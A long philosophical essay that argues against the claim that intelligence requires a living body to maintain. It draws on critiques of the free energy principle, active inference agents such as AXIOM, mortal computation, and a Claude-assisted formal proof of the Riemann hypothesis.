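The term "Markov blanket" comes from Judea Pearl's work on networks of causes and effects. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In a network where smoking causes bronchitis, and both bronchitis and colds cause coughing, the blanket of bronchitis is smoking, coughing and colds. Colds belong in the blanket because a cold would explain a patient's cough and so make bronchitis less likely. Once a doctor knows these three things about a patient, nothing else in the network, such as a tobacco tax that affects smoking, helps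 to predict bronchitis.

Friston used the Markov blanket to describe the boundaries of things. He divides the world into a system's internal states, the external states around it, and a blanket of sensory and active states in between. The outside affects the inside through the sensory states, and the inside affects the outside through the active ones. A cell's membrane is the usual example, but the blanket doesn't have to be a physical surface. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of retinal activity and eye movements, which together form a blanket between the visual cortex and the location of an object.

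In 2021 the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues objected that Friston had turned a tool for simplifying models into a claim about the real boundaries of things. They called the tool a Pearl blanket and the supposed real boundary a Friston blanket. A Pearl blanket belongs to a diagram, and a scientist who draws a different diagram of the same system may find a different blanket. Inferring a real boundary from the diagram requires assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply. The choice of boundary also matters for a coding agent, because whether it learns anything lasting depends on whether its files count as part of it.

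Kiverstein and colleagues discuss two related objections. Vicente Raja and colleagues point out that a living cell makes its own membrane, whereas the mathematics doesn't require a system to produce its blanket. Kathryn Nave adds that an organism constantly replaces its material, so a modeller has to know what holds it together before deciding which states form the blanket. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that each part of an organism can have its own blanket, and that the parts sustain one another because one part's output keeps another's input within the range it needs. They offer this as an informal sketch, which describes self-production in terms of blankets but doesn't explain why a system with a blanket should produce itself.

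### Everything that persists, or only some of it

The free energy principle describes what things must be doing, given that they exist, whereas many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* describes it as almost tautological and compares it with the principle of least action. Physicists can use least action to calculate the path of a ball, but it isn't a method for throwing one. Experiments can't falsify the mathematics of either principle, although they might show that a particular kind of system doesn't fit it.

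This breadth creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to use the principle to distinguish organisms from machines. If it covers everything that persists, it applies to both and can't distinguish them. Theorists have applied it to pebbles and pendulums, so it's hard to see how it could leave out a server in a data centre, which runs for years while its fans keep its temperature within limits.

If instead only some persisting things do active inference, or only some do the kind that matters, then those things must meet a further condition besides persisting. That condition separates organisms from machines, if anything does, and the question is whether a machine could meet it.

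Kiverstein and colleagues' condition is that a system must choose actions by their expected consequences. Machines can meet this condition, since their own example is a computer program, a simulated bacterium that learned chemotaxis. Real bacteria swim in straight runs and tumble to change direction. The simulated one tumbled while it was still learning what tumbling did, then switched to running when the expected gain in food from running exceeded the expected gain in information from another tumble.

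Other theorists suggest that the condition is the need to maintain a body, or mortal computation, in which a program can't outlive the hardware that runs it. Either might separate organisms from today's computers, but neither follows from the formulas of active inference.

Researchers also disagree about whether the principle describes anything that systems really do. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, who defend the principle, write that it leaves open whether systems actually minimise free energy or whether scientists can merely describe them that way. Kiverstein and colleagues reject this reading because they want models based on the principle to represent a real property of agents. If Ramstead and Sakthivadivel are right, the principle can't be used to identify a process that occurs in animals but not in machines, because it doesn't specify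 which process is occurring.

### Objections to the mathematics

Critics who checked the mathematics found that the principle applies less widely than Friston had said. But the restrictions don't favour organisms, so they don't give defenders of the third premise a version of the principle that fits only living things.

In 2013 Friston argued that the inside of any system with a Markov blanket will appear to infer what is happening outside. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined the argument step by step in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* and found that different papers had defined the blanket in two ways. One definition concerns which states directly influence which. The other is statistical and requires that the outside give no further information about the inside once the blanket's states are known. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that met each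 definition without meeting the other.

They also found a counterexample to the argument's central step, the claim that changes in a system's internal and active states can always be rewritten as reducing free energy. Their system met both definitions of a blanket, but nobody could rewrite its behaviour this way using beliefs that depended only on its internal states.

A newer version of the theory added assumptions that caused a different problem. Under them, the sensory states can affect the inside only through the active states, as if a person's eyes could reach the brain only through the hands. The active states, in turn, can affect the outside only through the sensory states. Biehl and colleagues question whether the words "sensory" and "active" still make sense for such a system.

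Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in 2021. They treated the criticisms as observations about an early formulation and used them to discuss which influences between states the free energy principle allows. Biehl and colleagues had left open whether the problems could be fixed. They also stressed that their results don't affect agents designed to minimise free energy. An engineer building one doesn't need to prove that free energy minimisation arises by itself.

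Aguilera and colleagues tested the principle on the simplest systems they thought could show the behaviour it describes. These systems have a few variables that push one another up or down in proportion to their size, with some random noise. Even in these systems, the required conditions held only for a very narrow range of settings.

One reason is that a causal boundary doesn't guarantee a statistical one. A woman in a windowless room, for example, might learn about the weather only from an outdoor thermometer. It reads 5°C now, but she remembers that it read −10°C this morning, which suggests there may still be ice on the pavement. Her internal state therefore carries information about the outside that the thermometer's present state doesn't, so the blanket fails even though everything she knows about the weather came through the thermometer. Any system with memory can break the condition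 this way.

The other main result is that the free energy principle may explain little about how an individual system behaves, even when the principle's conditions hold. Friston's argument describes how a system changes on average over many possible histories. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with the statement that organisms in a population act, on average, to maximise the number of genes they pass on. That could be true and still be a poor guide to what one animal will do next, which depends on its own past. The theory is meant to explain action, but when the influences between variables were weak, the path that strictly reduced free energy matched the system's real behaviour only if there was no noise and the agent observed its surroundings without affecting them.

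Ramstead and Sakthivadivel accept the calculations but reply that the principle never equated an individual system's path with the average one, although misleading notation in a 2020 paper made it appear to. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) also concedes that the usual version, which is about the probabilities of states, is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version about the probabilities of whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that a real system may violate the blanket condition for a time, and that this allows it to have a memory.

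These replies defend the principle mostly by claiming less for it. They also don't support the third premise, because none of the conditions involves life. If an animal and a robot had the same pattern of influences between their parts and their surroundings, either both would meet the conditions or neither would.

### Organisms with a history

Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer think the principle leaves out something essential to living things. Early versions assumed that, in the long run, the share of time a system spends in each state equals that state's probability, just as a fair coin lands heads on half of its flips. The order of earlier flips doesn't affect the next one. But a caterpillar turns into a butterfly and doesn't turn back, and a child who learns to ride a bicycle gains a range of new movements. In Kiverstein and colleagues' account of the argument, such changes alter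 which states are open to an organism and let it escape dangers that its old behavior would have led to.

Kiverstein and colleagues agree that history matters but think an active inference agent could have a history. An agent that explores has to accept more uncertainty for a while to reduce it later. They argue that this requires patterns of activity that form, dissolve and reform without settling. Any agent that learns a model also changes internally as it learns.

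If Di Paolo and his colleagues are right, the principle describes animals poorly, which weakens the first premise without strengthening the third. Dependence on history also isn't unique to organisms. The agent in MazeBench, for example, crossed an ice maze by using a rule it had discovered much earlier. A critic could answer that such an agent only fills in a structure its designers built, whereas an organism's history changes its body. That difference may be important, but it concerns how organisms build themselves, and a machine could do active inference without building itself.

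### AXIOM

Engineers have in fact built machines that do active inference. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe one that learns simple video games from the images on the screen. It has no neural network. Its model of a game has four parts:

1. The first part groups the pixels of each image into objects, each with a position, colour and shape.
2. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that what AXIOM learns about one ball applies to others like it.
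3. The third keeps a library of simple patterns of motion, such as a ball in free flight or a paddle moving left.
4. The fourth predicts which pattern an object will follow next and whether a reward will come. It uses AXIOM's action, the object's type and the distance to the nearest other object, among other things.

AXIOM updates its model after every frame. If no entry in one of the model's parts explains the new frame well enough, AXIOM adds one to that part. Every 500 frames, it looks for entries in the fourth part that it can merge. For example, if it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in several different places, merging those entries lets it predict a loss anywhere along the bottom edge.

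AXIOM chooses actions by simulating the results of various action sequences and picking the one with the lowest expected free energy. This score combines expected reward with expected information gain about how objects interact. In the game Explode, the expected information gain fell during training while the expected reward rose, so AXIOM explored less as its model improved.

Heins and colleagues tested it on ten games of their own, with 10,000 steps of play in each. They compared it with two deep reinforcement learning systems that learn from relatively little experience. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without building a model of the game, while DreamerV3 builds one. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs, where higher is better. Many games take points away for mistakes.

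| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

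According to Heins and colleagues, AXIOM did better than both BBF and DreamerV3, or about as well, in all ten games, but the averages support this for only eight. AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and did worse than both in Cross and Drive. It was also much smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

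The version without information gain earned more than the full version in eight games, though most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. It also beat both competing systems in nine games. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity can lead AXIOM into situations where it learns a lot but loses points. AXIOM's advantage over the other systems therefore comes mainly from its built-in assumptions about objects rather than from the part of active inference that makes an agent seek information. Merging mattered far more in some games, such as Gold, where AXIOM's reward fell from 190 to 45 without it.

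The games also suited AXIOM because they consist of single-coloured shapes that move along regular paths and occasionally collide, as its model assumes. BBF and DreamerV3 start without those assumptions, and they improved with more training on the games where they had seemed to do no better than chance.

Still, AXIOM passes three of the four tests of environmental sensitivity. It observes the results of its actions, it chooses actions partly for the information they provide, and what it learns makes lasting changes to its model without a separate training stage. It fails only the test of stakes. This refutes the third premise as it stands. The objection that a screen of coloured shapes is too poor an environment to count is about how much of the world machines can handle, which engineers may be able to improve.

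AXIOM came from VERSES, whose chief scientist was Friston. The company also sold decision-making software called Genius, and in its June newsletter VERSES (2025) reported that a major investment firm had upgraded to the business version. A year later, VERSES (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and operations because of its limited capital, the state of its products and the time it would take to earn revenue. Friston resigned. Companies with sound methods also run out of money, so this is weak evidence against active inference. But Heins and colleagues had left harder games, such as Minecraft and those on Atari consoles, to future work, and VERSES will no longer fund it.

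### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent can use the mathematics of active inference and still adapt badly. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* (Berndt and Shaw, 2026) proposes active inference as a basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and illustrates it with an agent that plays a simple version of Pong. The agent receives slightly noisy readings of the ball's position and speed, estimates where the ball really is, predicts where it will cross the paddle's line, and moves the paddle towards that point. Over 50 episodes, it intercepted 236 of 250 balls (94%), whereas random movements intercepted 19%.

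Berndt and Shaw then changed the physics halfway through each episode without changing the agent's model. When they made the ball three times as fast, the hit rate fell from 90% to 85%. When they added gravity, it fell to 50%. The agent still estimated the ball's current position as accurately as before. It missed more often because it kept predicting the ball's path as if there were no gravity, and this error affected every step of the forecast.

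The agent had a fixed, hand-written model, so it could not learn about gravity. It also had no curiosity, because it could always see the whole arena. No action would have given it more information than any other, so the information term dropped out of its score. On the four tests, this agent gets the same results as a thermostat. Calling a system an active inference agent therefore doesn't settle whether it has the abilities that are supposed to separate people from machines.

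AXIOM can learn new motions because it builds its model as it plays. Heins and colleagues tested it by changing how objects looked halfway through a game. It performed well when the objects changed shape, but when they changed colour, it treated them as new types of object and had to relearn how they moved, so its performance dipped and then recovered.

Berndt and Shaw suggest similar remedies for their own agent. It could learn its forecasting model from experience, or at least check its forecasts against what happens, as the Schema harness does for language models.

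### Larger worlds

Active inference agents have trouble planning far ahead because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten actions. One agent needed 65 actions to finish the fifth level of the game ls20, and there are about 10³⁹ sequences of that length. No computer could score them all, and AXIOM samples at most a few hundred plans.

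People break long plans into parts. Someone travelling abroad, for example, decides to fly before working out how to get to the airport. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes an agent that plans in a similar way. The agent records which states tend to follow which, uses this record to group states into larger regions, and plans a route between regions before planning the steps within them. It reached every goal in the tests, while an agent that planned only single steps failed more often as the goal got further away. The tests included standard reinforcement learning exercises, such as steering a point through a maze and getting an underpowered car up a hill, which are much simpler than acting in an unfamiliar kitchen.

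Other recent work is on a similar scale. *JAXbounce* (October 2026) aims to take active inference beyond environments with only a few variables, using a game like Pong, which reinforcement learning programs mastered long ago. Berndt and Shaw acknowledge that biologically inspired methods haven't matched deep learning on large, widely used benchmarks, and that planning far ahead with detailed models is unsolved. People also still do much of the design work. Engineers using Berndt and Shaw's framework have to specify an agent's preferences, its initial beliefs and the structure of its model, and Heins and colleagues name AXIOM's hand-made assumptions about objects as its main limitation.

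De Vries thinks active inference will prove most useful in robots. He points to the RoboCup football tournament, whose organisers hope that humanoid robots will beat the human world champions by mid-century. In his view, a team of toddlers would probably beat the current robot champions, even though language models rival experts at handling documents and writing software. He doubts that further work on the usual control and learning methods is the best way to close such a large gap.

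De Vries proposes spreading the calculation across the agent's model. Each part exchanges messages only with the parts directly connected to it and updates its beliefs when a new message arrives. This avoids the impossible sums that exact Bayesian updating would require. The process can also stop at any moment and leave a usable estimate, so a robot short of time or battery power could exchange fewer messages and act on a rougher guess. De Vries doesn't compare this method with existing ones, so he hasn't shown that robots built this way would play better football. But he treats the gap as a problem that engineers can solve, and his proposal assumes that machines can do active inference.

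Berndt and Shaw expect the most progress from combining active inference with deep learning, which is much easier to scale up. Schema already does something similar, without the free energy formulas, by having a large neural network write programs whose predictions the agent can test.

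## Whether intelligence requires a life to maintain

AXIOM fails only the test of having something at stake, because losing a game does it no harm. Someone who believes that intelligence requires what living things have can therefore accept that machines do active inference and argue instead that they have nothing at stake. On this view, a rabbit predicts and acts because it will die if it doesn't. It also holds that carrots and foxes mean something to the rabbit because they affect whether it survives, and that a machine with nothing at stake can't find meaning in anything.

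Kiverstein and colleagues used this idea to explain how organisms pick out what is relevant. The fourth premise makes it a requirement for intelligence. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on what "intelligence" includes.

### Regulation before the need arises

Homeostasis is the process of keeping conditions inside the body, such as temperature, within the limits that allow survival. Corcoran and colleagues describe it in terms of surprise. A living fish occupies only a few of the states its body could be in. On dry land it is in a highly surprising state and will die unless it gets back to the water quickly, whereas a rabbit on dry land is in one of its usual states. Which states are surprising therefore depends on the kind of body, and an organism stays alive by avoiding them.

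In allostasis, as Pezzulo and Levin explain, an organism anticipates that a condition will move away from its target and compensates before this happens. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger whenever its battery falls to 20% only corrects a shortage that has already begun. This rule fails in a building so large that the trip back uses 30% of the battery. A robot that predicts this and charges before it leaves is regulating in advance.

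Allostasis connects staying alive with intelligence because it requires some kind of model of what will happen. Pezzulo and Levin think advanced cognition grew out of this sort of regulation, as evolution extended it to more distant places and times. That may well be how animals came to plan, but it doesn't follow that a system with a different history needs a body to regulate before it can plan.

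Pezzulo and Levin treat self-maintenance as a promising design principle rather than a condition of intelligence. They write that the ability to sustain oneself comes before everything else in organisms, but "not necessarily in artificial systems". Following the psychologist William James, they define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and they add the ability to take on new kinds of problem. They still advise engineers to design for autonomy from the start, and they list self-maintenance among the milestones for future machines.

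### Computation that dies with its hardware

Anyone with a copy of a language model's weights can run the model on another suitable computer, so destroying one computer doesn't destroy what the model learned. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this immortal computation and contrasted it with mortal computation, in which what a system learns can't be separated from the hardware that learned it. For example, a cyclist can teach a friend to ride but can't copy the skill across, because it consists of changes to the cyclist's own brain and body. Alexander Ororbia and Friston developed the idea of mortal computation in 2023 and connected it with the way organisms sustain themselves.

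In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that "immortal" computation, which can be separated from the hardware it runs on, takes a lot of energy. A digital computer has to correct errors continually to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Brains use so little energy that, on this argument, they can't work the same way. If they compute at all, their computations are probably inseparable from their cells.

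This argument is about energy use, and a system that uses more energy to reach an answer still reaches it. Computation in silicon can also be mortal. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson configured reprogrammable chips using a procedure modelled on evolution. Some of the resulting circuits relied on how close their parts were to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, a problem Thompson tried to overcome by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

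Thompson's circuits depended on their hardware but did nothing to maintain it. Depending on a body is therefore different from having to maintain one, although every animal does both.

### Four things that might need a life

Self-maintenance might be necessary for any of four things:

- Competence: the ability to solve problems and achieve goals in many kinds of environment.
- Understanding: a grasp of what things are and how they are connected.
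- Goals of one's own: aims that matter to the system itself, and not only to the people who build or use it.
- Consciousness: as the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it, there being something it is like to be that system.

Seth uses "intelligence" for competence alone and treats consciousness as a separate matter. People easily confuse such traits because a healthy adult has them all. Macrine (2026) suggests that human brains evolved to take fluent conversation as a sign of a mind because, until recently, only living, vulnerable beings could hold one. People respond this way even when they know they are talking to a machine. If this hypothesis is right, the feeling that a chatbot must want something is unreliable. The feeling that nothing could be intelligent without being alive comes from the same limited experience and is no more reliable.

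### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude moved well ahead of him near the end.

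Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes Alpöge's proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running all 175,187 files through Lean's core checker. A second, independently written checker then examined everything the main theorems depend on. Neither checker found an error.

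Claude has no body to keep alive, and a failed attempt did it no harm. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. If proving it takes competence, then very high competence doesn't require self-maintenance.

A defender of the premise could answer that Lean was Claude's environment. An agent writing a formal proof normally submits a step, reads the error message and tries again, and it's hard to imagine anyone producing 17 million valid lines without doing this. Formalising even a known proof takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a team of agents that took almost two weeks and about six billion output tokens to produce a version that Lean accepted.

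It is less clear how much Claude used Lean while looking for the argument. An earlier case suggests that discovery can depend on the checker much less than formalisation does. In August 2026, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. TechSpot reports that it then turned to a related question, what share of the zeros must lie on the line, and improved on the previous figure of 41.6%. Along the way, 650 ideas failed, and 60 instances of Claude explored different approaches and checked the work. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians did so while Claude and another employee produced the Lean version. The discovery therefore came before the formal proof, although Claude had other feedback from the hundreds of short programs it wrote.

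Claude worked in a closed loop, so the proof is not evidence that a system could work without one. But the agent had nothing at stake in that loop, because when Lean rejects a step, the agent only learns that the step is wrong.

The defender could also point out that Alpöge is alive and that living people wrote the mathematics Claude learned from. That makes living people part of the proof's history, but human mathematicians also learn most of what they know from others. In August, Claude also changed the question when the original one proved too hard. Pezzulo and Levin list forming new goals when old ones are out of reach as one of the abilities of living things.

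Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI because a checker can establish for certain whether a step is valid. Animals can do things that no current machine can. Pezzulo and Levin describe flatworms whose heads quickly disintegrated in a solution of barium. The worms had never encountered this problem, but they grew new heads that worked despite the barium. Their skill is rebuilding a body, so it naturally requires a body that rebuilds itself. The example doesn't show that planning a journey or proving a theorem requires one too.

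### Understanding without needs

If understanding an idea means being able to apply it in new situations and see what follows from it, understanding is a kind of competence, and the same evidence applies. Claude had to combine ideas from several parts of number theory in a way nobody had before. People then had to work to understand the proof. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide to it, which he wrote with AI help, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

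People who say that AI doesn't understand often mean that it lacks knowledge that comes from bodily experience. A thirsty animal, they might say, knows what water is in a way that a system trained on chemistry textbooks doesn't. This is plausible for thirst, hunger and pain, because knowing what they are may partly depend on having felt them. It is much less plausible for prime numbers, because a mathematician's metabolism keeps her alive while she works but doesn't help explain how she sees that a step in her argument is valid.

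Even with water, someone who had never been thirsty would miss little. They could still learn where to find it, what it dissolves and why a lost hiker needs it. They would lack the experience of thirst, which is a matter of consciousness, but they could still think about water.

### A robot that earns its electricity

Alpöge had hoped since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas Claude worked on it because someone asked. A rabbit didn't choose its hunger either, since evolution gave it that drive, so the difference can't simply be that Claude's aims came from outside. Hunger seems to be the rabbit's own because the rabbit will starve if it doesn't eat.

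In *Enactivism and the well-being of Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall (2026) defends a version of the view that intelligence requires a life to maintain. Enactivists hold that only beings that produce and sustain themselves can have minds. Language models don't produce or sustain themselves, since companies make them through a long industrial process. Benthall adds that enactivism doesn't rule out artificial life, because it defines life by what a system does. He tentatively suggests that minds depend on flows of energy rather than of information.

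Suppose a robot cleans offices and has to pay for its own electricity, so it stops running if it earns too little. This wouldn't make it a better cleaner than a robot with the same program and free electricity, because needing to earn money wouldn't give it the skill to fold a towel. The need might give the robot an incentive to learn, but its developers could provide the same incentive by scoring its work.

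Having to keep its battery charged doesn't obviously give a robot goals of its own. If it stops on Friday and someone recharges it on Monday with its memory intact, it has lost only the time it was off. Its situation is more like an animal's if running out of power erases its memory and there is no backup, and even more so if it has to buy and fit its own spare parts. An enactivist could still object that the robot replaces its parts but doesn't produce them.

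*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) uses "deep alignment" to mean that an AI really has values, which could then agree with people's, instead of only behaving as if it had them. Kiefer thinks that objectives modelled on homeostasis are not enough for this, because a digital program pursues an objective only when other parts of its code read a number and adjust its behaviour. The number is not good or bad in itself, and a goal of survival just adds another number.

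Kiefer argues that in living things, physical fluctuations are part of the agent's beliefs and desires, which allows an animal to revise even deep drives such as fear. A program can change itself too, but only as its current objective directs, and its lowest level of rules stays fixed. He concludes that genuine valuing requires a strong form of mortal computation, in which the physical behaviour of the hardware and the agent's thinking are the same process.

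The contrast is less sharp than Kiefer suggests. A person can lose a fear but can't change the chemistry by which neurons work, and a program can rewrite nearly everything above the level of the processor. It's also hard to see how physical noise turns an objective into a value. As a first step towards mortal computation, Kiefer mentions replacing a program's software-generated random numbers with random signals from the hardware. But the program would behave much as before, and the change doesn't explain why it would start to care about anything.

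Kiefer's account also gives little support to the idea that values come from the need to survive. His definition of life is broad enough to include fire, and he argues that self-preservation is not the essence of agency. He thinks life tends most fundamentally towards change, and clinging to one structure regardless of the consequences is characteristic of cancer. Pezzulo and Levin point out that people can sacrifice their own safety for commitments and social values. For example, a firefighter who enters a burning house is pursuing a goal of her own that may kill her.

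### Whether a simulated need is a need

Functionalists hold that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays in a system, not because of what the system is made of. They can reply that if self-maintenance matters, engineers could build it into a machine or simulate it. For example, a program could store a number that represents energy, lower it with every action and prioritize raising it when it gets low.

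The usual answer is that a simulated need is not a need, because no tissue dies when the number representing it reaches zero, and the programmer can start again. The online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* includes a well-known response to such arguments, which is that some simulations do what the original does. A simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet.

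A program that gives priority to restoring a falling number, such as a simulated energy level, can plan ahead to avoid a shortage just as a hungry animal does. A simulated need is therefore enough for competence, since simulated planning is still planning. It does not give the program anything at stake, just as simulated rain does not make anything wet. A system has a need only if it would lose something when the need went unmet, and resetting the number restores everything this program loses.

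This answer works against simulated needs but not engineered ones. A cleaning robot's battery really does run down, and a robot with no backup can lose everything it has learned. Kiefer, Benthall and Seth all allow that an artificial system could be alive in the relevant sense.

Real dependence may still not be enough to give a system goals of its own. A car engine run without oil will be ruined for good, but nobody thinks this matters to the car. Enactivists would say this is because the car cannot produce itself or act in time to prevent the damage. Others would say it is because the car has no feelings. If a loss matters only to something that feels, then having goals of one's own depends on consciousness, and self-maintenance is relevant only if consciousness requires it.

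### A person kept alive by machines

Suppose machines do all the work of keeping a woman's body alive. They breathe for her, pump and filter her blood, feed her through a tube and control her temperature. She can't move, but she is awake and can spell out words with her eyes. She can still solve equations, understand jokes, look forward to her daughter's visit and feel pain. She has all four things on the list without doing anything to maintain her body.

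A woman kept alive by machines doesn't do the work of staying alive, but she will die if they fail. A cleaning robot with a backup works for its electricity but loses almost nothing by running out. Animals both do the work and face the risk of dying. The woman still wants to see her daughter, which suggests that the risk matters more to having goals than the work does. Even the risk may be unnecessary, because she would still want that if the machines could never fail.

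One reply is that she formed her goals and learned to think during years when her body maintained itself. A person who had been on the machines since birth would be a better test, but no such person exists. This reply supports only the claim that self-maintenance is part of how people develop, which is weaker than the claim that intelligence consists in self-maintenance or always depends on it.

Another reply is that the woman's cells still maintain themselves, since each neuron has to use the oxygen and sugar the machines deliver to keep itself in repair. This is true, but it changes the original argument, which was that carrots and foxes matter to a rabbit because the rabbit has to act to stay alive. The woman's neurons don't look for food or run from anything. Liver cells also maintain themselves, and they aren't intelligent. If a mind needs self-maintaining cells, it must be for some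 other reason, and there are some candidates in Seth's work on consciousness.

### Consciousness and living cells

Seth calls his view biological naturalism. He holds that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be based on carbon. He mainly argues against the idea that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out.

In a famous thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. It seems odd that consciousness should fade during the operation while the person goes on talking about it normally, so many people conclude that a silicon brain could be conscious too.

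Seth doubts that such parts are possible. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some of the electrical spikes that neurons send also protect them from a build-up of damaging metabolic by-products. A silicon neuron would have no such by-products to clear, but to work with neighbouring neurons it would have to imitate spikes whose timing depends on a chemistry it lacks.

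These details make an exact replacement much less likely, but they don't show which features of a neuron matter for consciousness. Seth accepts that his arguments don't disprove the computational view. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Thompson's chips, for example, depended on their physical details but were not alive.

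The argument about silicon neurons also matters less for competence than for consciousness. Engineers didn't have to copy a mathematician's brain to build a system that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis. The system reached the result with a different internal design.

The dispute over consciousness affects the fourth premise only if intelligence requires consciousness. Seth thinks the two are probably independent in principle, though he allows that some forms of intelligence may need consciousness. The Riemann proof makes it hard to defend the premise by appealing to consciousness, because either Claude is conscious without a life to maintain, or some of the most difficult reasoning ever done does not require consciousness.
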